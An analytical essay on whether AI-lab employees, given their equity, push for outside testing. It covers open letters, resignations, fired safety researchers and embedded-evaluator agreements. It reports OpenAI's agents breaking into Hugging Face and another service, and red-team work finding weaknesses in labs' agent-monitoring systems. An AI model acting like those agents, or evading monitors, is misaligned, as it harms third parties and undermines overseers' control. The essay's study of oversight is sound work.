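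The signatories wrote that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this, which presumably refers to arrangements such as OpenAI's nonprofit board. Until governments oversee the labs effectively, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

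- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- Staff should be free to raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

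The second commitment comes closest to independent scrutiny, because an outside organisation would hear about problems from the people who had found them. But the organisation would learn only what staff chose to report, and it would have no right to test a model, read internal records or delay a release. The signatories wanted to protect staff who reported problems, but did not say who would investigate the reports.

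Signing was risky for the OpenAI staff. The company had just promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, which met part of the first demand in advance, but it still decided who could sell in its tender offers. Managers also controlled the current employees' jobs and future grants. The only current employee who signed by name worked for Google DeepMind, which cannot stop staff from selling Alphabet shares on the stock market. This fits the earlier account of tender offers, but one person is too few to show that the others stayed anonymous because their company controlled share sales.

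### Staff support for a California bill

Three months later, a larger group of employees backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which OpenAI opposed. The legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged support for it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

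The signatories warned that AI models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. That sentence describes labs testing their own models, but the bill's final text would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check that they were complying with it. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Its supporters were therefore backing a form of outside examination, though not an outside test before each release.

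The number of current employees who signed is uncertain. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the bill's sponsors, who later claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies". Axios' count included former staff, so fewer than 120 current employees signed. Hinton signed as a former Google researcher, and the sponsors also listed him among their academic supporters. Jan Leike, who also signed, had left OpenAI, where he had helped to lead work on controlling very advanced AI.

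OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, so any OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting the company. The law would have imposed costs on OpenAI, but also on every other large developer, so it would have hurt a lab's position against its rivals less than a test that one lab undertook alone. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

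### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. All 1,134 original signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worried that automating AI research could make AI systems improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

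The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

The signatories did not ask for outside examination of any lab, and they mentioned oversight only as something society might need more time to strengthen. An agreement to slow down would probably need outsiders to check each lab's compliance, since no company would trust its rivals to comply, but the signatories did not say this explicitly.

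A few of them went further in the 70 comments published with the letter. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems "beyond independent scrutiny". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, said that governance would need "rigorous, transparent, and verifiable evaluations". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more openness about training and about how labs use models internally, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding regulation. These comments come closer to calling for independent scrutiny than the letter does, but none of the four said who should examine their own employer's next model.

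The letter's caution helped it attract signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the letter asked only for preparation, avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and did not describe the worst dangers in detail. People who thought it was too early to slow down could therefore sign. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful if done carelessly. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the letter's writers of "softpedaling" and doubted that stronger oversight would solve the problem. thezvi also found the wording soft, but thought a blunter letter would have lost signatories.

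Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic noted that its research from the month before pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote more conditionally that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic researcher and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported.

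Coxon's post did not specify those conditions. He told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he was worried about the future. He was therefore objecting to the race rather than exposing a hidden fault in a particular model. An outside test might find such a fault, but could not by itself slow the race.

Anthropic employees must work for six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four. A new researcher with a $4 million grant on a four-year schedule would have earned an eighth of it, or $500,000, by staying another two months. Anyone who resigned at that point, for any reason, would have lost the other $3.5 million. Coxon's actual grant may have been larger or smaller.

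Giving up this equity made his warning more credible. Some people suspect that labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messages could be marketing ahead of the two companies' stock market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. An employee with shares might profit from such marketing, but Coxon had no Anthropic shares left. He still had OpenAI equity, which could have given him a reason to attack its rival, but he also criticised OpenAI, saying many people there had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

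Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a researcher, wrote that labs carried on partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they believed they were racing less responsible rivals. He said many staff "desperately want to slow down". Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

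Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, made the most direct statement about money, saying he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of surviving, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. If he held $8 million in shares, like the employee in the earlier example, and meant one percentage point, then at that rate he would accept the $400,000 loss from an outside test that raised the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Someone with these values would support almost any test they believed made a real difference to catastrophic risk.

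However, nobody had offered Thomas that trade, so he gave up nothing by making the remark. He did not say whether he thought outside testing would improve the odds, and someone who believed Anthropic was safer than its rivals might think that delaying its models would worsen them. His remark is good evidence that he does not put his shares first, but it is weak evidence of his views on scrutiny.

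### How many people signed

A far larger share of staff signed the November 2023 letter than signed any letter about oversight. The table compares the four letters, using the highest reported total for 2023.

| Letter | Signatures | Share of staff | Main demand | Outside examination | Position of management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | 747 | 97 percent of OpenAI | Replace the directors and reinstate Altman | None | Many executives signed |
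| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, including 5 current staff | At most about 0.5 percent of OpenAI | Protect people who raise concerns | An independent body would hear concerns | OpenAI had already withdrawn its threats to vested equity |
| Support for SB 1047, September 2024 | About 120 current and former staff | Unknown | Make the bill law | The bill required annual audits | OpenAI opposed the bill |
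| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | About 10 percent of Anthropic, 3 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of Google DeepMind | Government help to develop tools for pacing AI | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

The signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier* come from Andrew Trask's count, reproduced by thezvi. Trask divided 546 Anthropic signatories by 5,567 employees, 350 at OpenAI by 10,473, and 199 at Google by 10,219. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where anyone can list an employer. His figure for Anthropic is close to the 5,300 that NPR gave in November. His figure for OpenAI is much higher than the roughly 4,000 staff it had in 2025, though the company has probably grown since. With 4,000 staff, OpenAI's rate would be almost 9 percent instead of 3.3. The Google rate is also unreliable because the signatories included people outside DeepMind, such as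 a security executive at Google Cloud.

No plausible correction brings any of these rates near 97 percent, but the letters needed different numbers of people. The November 2023 signatories were threatening to leave, and the threat would have been weak if only a tenth as many had signed. *Pacing the Frontier* was meant to show that respected researchers at competing labs agreed, which it could do with a small share of staff. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were also 770 people in the same crisis who could telephone each other overnight, whereas Trask's three groups contained more than 26,000 people, most of whom had never met.

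The letters also grew differently after publication. In 2023, most of the OpenAI employees who had not signed overnight signed within a day. *Pacing the Frontier* passed 1,200 names on its second day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). It gained 190 names in the five days after launch, less than 1 percent of the roughly 25,000 people in Trask's count who had not already signed.

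Employees in 2026 were evidently under much less pressure to follow their colleagues, so a signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of what the signer believed than a late signature in November 2023. But it is weaker evidence of bargaining power, because the 2026 signatories did not threaten to resign. Neither did those who signed Right to Warn, though they came closer to a threat than the 2026 signatories by insisting on their freedom to speak publicly until companies provided a proper channel.

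Anthropic employees signed the letter at about five times the rate of Google employees, which does not fit a simple theory that equity keeps people quiet. The value of Google shares depends on much more than AI models, so a slowdown would probably cost Google employees a smaller part of their wealth. Anthropic's staff held shares in one AI company, which had filed confidential listing papers in June. The signing rates can't isolate the effect of shares, because Anthropic recruited heavily from people who worried about AI safety and its chief executive signed too. Still, a large financial stake did not stop hundreds of people from signing a letter that their company supported.

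### Signing when managers agree

Skeptics can argue that such a signature carries almost no risk. The signatories were asking Washington to prepare something that their own chief executives had called for. In June, Anthropic said that the world needed a mechanism to slow or pause AI development, and less than a week later Altman and Pachocki wrote that a global body should eventually be able to help slow it, Hindustan Times reported. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

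Shareholders also had little to fear from the request, because preparing tools does not delay any release and any later agreement would apply to many labs at once.

The numbers are consistent with this objection. About 120 people signed when OpenAI opposed their position, and more than nine times as many signed when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with them. But in the two years between the letters, the labs hired thousands of people and the risks became more obvious. Many who signed in July 2026 had just learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and might have signed regardless of what their managers thought.

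Even with official support, nearly a quarter of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew that their employer would endorse the letter. Others may have worried about how strangers online or a future employer would react. Those who signed by name took less risk than the four anonymous OpenAI employees in 2024, but many of their colleagues apparently still saw some risk.

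Staff have also opposed deals that their managers were considering. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, hundreds of employees at the two companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for limits on military uses of AI, while their companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Like Google employees' campaigns in 2018, the letter was about how customers would use the technology, not about letting outsiders inspect it.

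This weakens the idea that fear of managers is the only reason staff rarely demand outside testing, since hundreds of people will oppose their employers when they think a use of AI is wrong. Protests about who should test a model and for how long are harder to organise, because reasonable colleagues can disagree about the details and the labs already run their own tests. Money may still matter, but the military letter put money at risk too, because losing a contract means losing revenue.

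A letter that managers support can also help staff and managers learn what rival labs would accept, which they need to know because each lab says it cannot safely slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI lab Thinking Machines, said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, gave a similar reason. The military letter's signatories also wanted staff at competing companies to know where the others stood.

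A company's public agreement also makes it safer for employees to speak up later. An OpenAI engineer who wanted slower development could quote the company's endorsement to her manager, which she could not have done in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The endorsement would help her less if she wanted an outside test of a particular model, because OpenAI endorsed tools for pacing the whole industry.

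It is harder to show that the letters changed what managers were willing to say. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other technology companies had signed their own letter calling for collective preparation for superintelligence, TheWrap reported. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Altman and Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. The same week brought news of a previously unreported incident at Anthropic and evidence linking OpenAI's agents to another cyberattack, according to Hindustan Times. Any of these events could have influenced the executives.

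The chief executives also made their statements in June, before the July letter, so managers may have influenced staff. Staff probably influenced managers too, since many of the people who wrote the companies' research on automation would have been colleagues of those who signed. Some skeptics say the companies had financial reasons to delay their listings, and President Trump hinted at ulterior motives behind the executives' calls. A lab that wants more time for its own reasons might welcome a worried letter from staff.

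### Where the critics went

Former employees have supplied much of the boldest criticism. Of the seven people who signed Right to Warn by name, only Nanda still worked at the company he was criticising. Coxon published his warning as he resigned. Critics who leave can no longer threaten to resign, the threat that gave the November 2023 signatories their power, and they no longer see how the company makes decisions. Colleagues who stay may be less worried or more attached to their unvested shares.

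But several critics left one lab for another. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed Right to Warn as former OpenAI employees, and both names appear under Anthropic in akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list. Leike's name, which Axios listed among the supporters of SB 1047, also appears there under Anthropic. Nanda signed as a Google employee in both 2024 and 2026, so at least one critic who used his own name was still working for the same company two years later.

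These moves can leave the critics who might press for independent scrutiny where they are least needed. If people who distrust OpenAI's managers go to Anthropic, OpenAI loses staff who might have demanded outside testing, while Anthropic gains staff whose views its managers already partly share. Anthropic's higher signing rate is consistent with this, but its founders left OpenAI over safety, so its rate would probably have been higher even without these moves.

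The September statements are the best evidence that some bold critics have stayed. Hubinger, Marks and Thomas spoke under their own names about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, when bad publicity could have lowered the value of their shares. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, some of the people with the largest stakes are also the most worried. But Coxon said senior people often softened their language in the press and expressed their fear privately. Senior employees have also kept building the technology despite their worry.

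Some employees made much larger personal sacrifices than signing their names. Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms when he thought it would cost him about $1.7 million, and Coxon gave up his whole Anthropic grant. Their decisions are strong evidence against the claim that everyone who warns about AI is protecting an investment. But they are two people from companies that employ thousands, and both made their sacrifice as they left, so neither case shows that staff who stay will risk that much to get outside scrutiny.

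People who leave can sometimes provide scrutiny themselves. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, according to Nolan. He told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees like him know which questions to ask a lab, and they no longer need its approval for promotion. But they can see its unreleased models only if the lab allows it or a law requires it.

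## Has employee pressure led labs to accept outside testing?

Labs have let outsiders examine more of their work since 2023, but the public record doesn't show that staff pressure caused any of the main steps. Governments, accidents and rival companies are better explanations for most of them. The record mainly shows employees helping outside testers who already have access, or complaining that testers have too little time.

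Employees can get a company to start outside testing, keep it going by finding data and answering the testers' questions, or report that managers have cut it short. The first takes the most evidence to prove, because it requires showing that managers were unwilling or undecided, that employees asked for testing, and that managers agreed because employees asked. One person can help testers or report that testing was cut short, so those cases are easier to find.

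### Outside testing before July 2026

OpenAI let a small group called ARC Evals test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The testers checked whether the model could copy itself or acquire money and computing power. They had early versions and could not train them further, so the results were weak evidence of the final model's full capabilities. OpenAI described the work as part of its programme of inviting experts to look for faults.

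Former staff had a part in this. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. Their contacts there presumably made it easier to get access, but they asked for it as outsiders. In December 2023 ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit called METR, according to the dated list of posts on METR's website.

Governments led the next steps. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that both staff and outsiders would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's testing institute access to new models before release. The British institute was also testing models by agreement. These announcements show that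 governments were asking for outside testing. They are weak evidence that employees had no influence, because official announcements rarely mention engineers who argued for a policy in private.

These promises were voluntary. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported in December 2024 that no binding American rule required companies to run safety tests or submit to them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the British testing organisation Apollo Research, told the paper that without hard constraints a company could easily persuade itself to cut testing "a little bit short" to keep up with rivals.

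Later laws have not removed that temptation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks, but does not require them to use any. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. In the clearest attempt by staff to help make outside examination compulsory, some lab employees publicly supported the California bill that would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

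By the summer of 2026, outside reviews were becoming routine. METR lists six reviews or tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work between October 2025 and June 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. All six came out before the attack on Hugging Face and the employee letter that followed it, so neither event can explain why outside reviews began.

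### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine its records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

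The attack is the obvious reason for the investigation, because a company that has just admitted losing control of its agents needs someone else to confirm its account of what happened. Employees then helped the investigators. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was their technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

About three weeks after Sam Altman promised in September to admit more outside evaluators, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang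 said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had not managed to get removed.

OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Wang's account of her own case is consistent with the second claim. The company has published no evidence against any of them, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished people for cooperating with investigators or for something any employer would forbid.

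OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers gives their colleagues reason to be careful about what they share with evaluators. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked the company to set out what employees may share, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use their dismissal as an excuse for abandoning it. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

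Balesni's fear that OpenAI would end its relationship with METR has not come true. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found new weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed another agreement with METR. The letter may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to withdraw, but the company had also made its promise publicly.

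### Why Anthropic and OpenAI made the September pledges

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that every frontier lab should admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The essay calls for slower development so that safety work can keep up. The evaluators would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to judge how it trains models as well as the finished product, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs. Altman called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

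*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) came out four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while several of his former colleagues were publicly agreeing with him. Amodei did not cite staff pressure as a reason for his change of mind, though a chief executive would not necessarily admit to giving way to his staff. He cited the use of AI to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack. The essay mentions employees as people who had weighed AI's benefits and risks with him since Anthropic began. Anthropic also already published outside reviews of its risk reports, so the pledge extended an existing policy.

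OpenAI shows slightly more sign of staff influence. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside the company in recent weeks. He didn't say who had raised it, and managers would have discussed it anyway after an attack by the company's own agents. His pledge on evaluators is easier to explain, since it answered a proposal a rival had published that day.

### What the labs have done since

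Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

Publication was harder to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that both labs had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR that came close to the pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters report, says six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly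 the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Lab | Agreed work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assess risks and publish the results | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
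| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which employees they may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
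| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators the most freedom. The company cannot veto their findings, and if it removes a passage, they can publicly question the decision without revealing what the passage said. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, the same principle that stops accountants from owning shares in companies they audit. Accenture's independence is less clear, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a report that frightened those customers could hurt its sales.

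METR is freer to criticize labs bluntly. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs have given it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A lab can still punish METR by ending its access to the lab's models.

OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with choosing credible partners and acting when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the terms fall short of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to a White House accord signed in late September and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

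Restrictions on what Apollo can publish limit what OpenAI employees can achieve by talking to it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check before using a new model internally. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. It's a real safeguard, but the engineer would still need to be among the staff OpenAI had allowed Apollo to interview. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

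### Complaints about testing that was too short

Staff's best-documented contribution has been revealing rushed testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier models. Both reports relied on people familiar with the tests, most of them unnamed. OpenAI responded to the second report by citing automated tests and a more efficient process.

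Outsiders learned something from those leaks that they could not have learned from a company's press release, and leaking anonymously is less risky for an employee than signing a letter. But there is no public evidence that either led OpenAI to restore the lost time. The three months of accounts from 2026 also provide no such evidence, since Mother Jones published the six-day figure only after the Hugging Face investigation had finished.

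Some employees complain only when they leave. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said that his safety team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left. These were the employees most likely to help an outside tester or notice that a test had been cut. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the law firm's review of Altman's conduct gave employees no way to share information confidentially. An outside investigation can therefore miss what staff know, even when the company hires the investigators.

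### Laws, incidents, customers and rivals

Most other pressures on labs, such as laws and lawsuits, don't depend on how much equity employees hold. In the week that OpenAI announced its four evaluators, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing it. Both are partly right, because the accord is voluntary but a company facing a state attorney general has good reason to look as though it is keeping its word. The lawsuit itself is unlikely to have produced the agreements, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement.

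Accidents also happen whether or not employees own shares, and victims and outside researchers can expose them. In September a coalition of researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a cyberattack in May on another software service, Hindustan Times reported. The news would have come out even if staff with equity had kept quiet.

Customers are the least documented influence. Businesses that handle sensitive data may want proof that a model is safe, and Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. If customers ask for tests, staff have less need to push for them, because a test that wins sales raises the share price.

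The influence of rivals' example depends more directly on the workforce. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of how Anthropic spreads its practices. When a recruit joins because of some responsible policy, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the policy.

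This is the closest thing to direct testimony that workers can push a lab towards better practice, but it comes from a chief executive who benefits from the story, and he doesn't say that outside testing was ever the policy in question. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a policy whether or not it decided their choice. Still, recruits have an advantage over serving employees because they own no shares in the company they are pressuring. They may lose money by choosing a safer lab that offers less, but they don't lose any by criticising the lab they turn down.

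### The trust and the safety committee

Both leading labs also have a body that can overrule managers and whose members are meant to have no reason to care about the share price. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees. It can appoint and remove four directors, but the founders control the vote on the other three.

Experts interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt how much the trust guarantees. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees can replace most of the directors, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. The founders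 and shareholders can also dissolve the trust if they act together.

Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial one, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. Paul Christiano, whose organisation tested GPT-4, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer.

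Most of the foundation's other directors don't have that separation, because many of them sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest because it owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $222 billion at the August 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If halting a release cut that valuation by 5 percent, it would cost the foundation about $11 billion that it could have spent on charity. Even a committee member with no shares would therefore be reducing the money available for the foundation's other work by halting the release.

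The committee's right to halt a release also doesn't mean that it regularly does so. Normally, an internal group assesses a model, and then OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Aprill points out that companies have to disclose very little about their governance, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard the committee presses the company.

These bodies rely partly on employees to tell them about problems. The three fired researchers, for example, addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. The bodies also need staff to accept their decisions, as the directors who dismissed Altman found in November 2023. Kolter's committee has a firmer legal footing than that board had, but an agreement with an attorney general can't stop researchers from resigning.

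### Is scarce talent enough?

Those who trust employee leverage can argue that labs already give way to it. Labs pay extraordinary sums for researchers and, if Amodei is right, copy a rival's policies when candidates cite them. Admitting six evaluators would hurt a lab less than losing a team. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its new evaluators, for more than $5 billion, or about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which suggests how much a lab values scarce expertise. If refusing outside testing would drive away one such group, OpenAI should accept any test that costs its owners less than that. The figure overstates the value of the staff alone, because the price would also have covered Goodfire's software, but losing a few people could plausibly matter that much.

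On the opposite view, that leverage runs out when scrutiny becomes expensive. A hypothetical lab might hire 1,000 people a year with stock worth $1.5 million each. Suppose that refusing outside evaluators meant it had to offer every recruit 10 percent more:

1,000 × $1.5 million × 10% = $150 million a year

A delay that permanently lowered an $852 billion valuation by 1 percent would cost the owners $8.5 billion, as much as 57 years of the extra pay. Managers would therefore give recruits the extra pay and refuse the delay. Current staff have less reason than candidates to object to that refusal, because they would share the loss from a delay.

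The two calculations differ mainly in whether researchers are replaceable. Extra pay can attract another good engineer, but it may not attract another person who understands how a particular model was trained. If senior safety researchers are irreplaceable and willing to leave over outside testing, the first calculation is right. OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers at once, which suggests that its managers thought either that the company could do without them or that keeping them would be worse. At least five safety specialists left in early 2024, and the company kept growing.

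The record since September does not settle the argument, because the labs have not yet had to accept scrutiny that seriously hurts their business. Anthropic went public five weeks after it admitted METR, and its shares were priced above their original range, so the six evaluators evidently did not alarm investors. An employee with shares in Anthropic could support that arrangement without losing anything.

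### The three tests applied

Staff pressure should be relied on only if it works when scrutiny is costly, it works without management's approval, and employees specifically ask for outside examination.

The record contains no clear case in which employee pressure led a lab to accept outside testing that required a sacrifice, such as a delayed release. The September pledges cover inspection and reporting, but neither lab promised to delay a release over a bad finding. When scrutiny threatened something the labs valued, such as trade secrets, they bargained to limit it, and OpenAI kept control over which employees its evaluators may interview. Staff helped reveal the rushed tests of 2024 and 2025, but no public evidence shows that this secured more time for testing.

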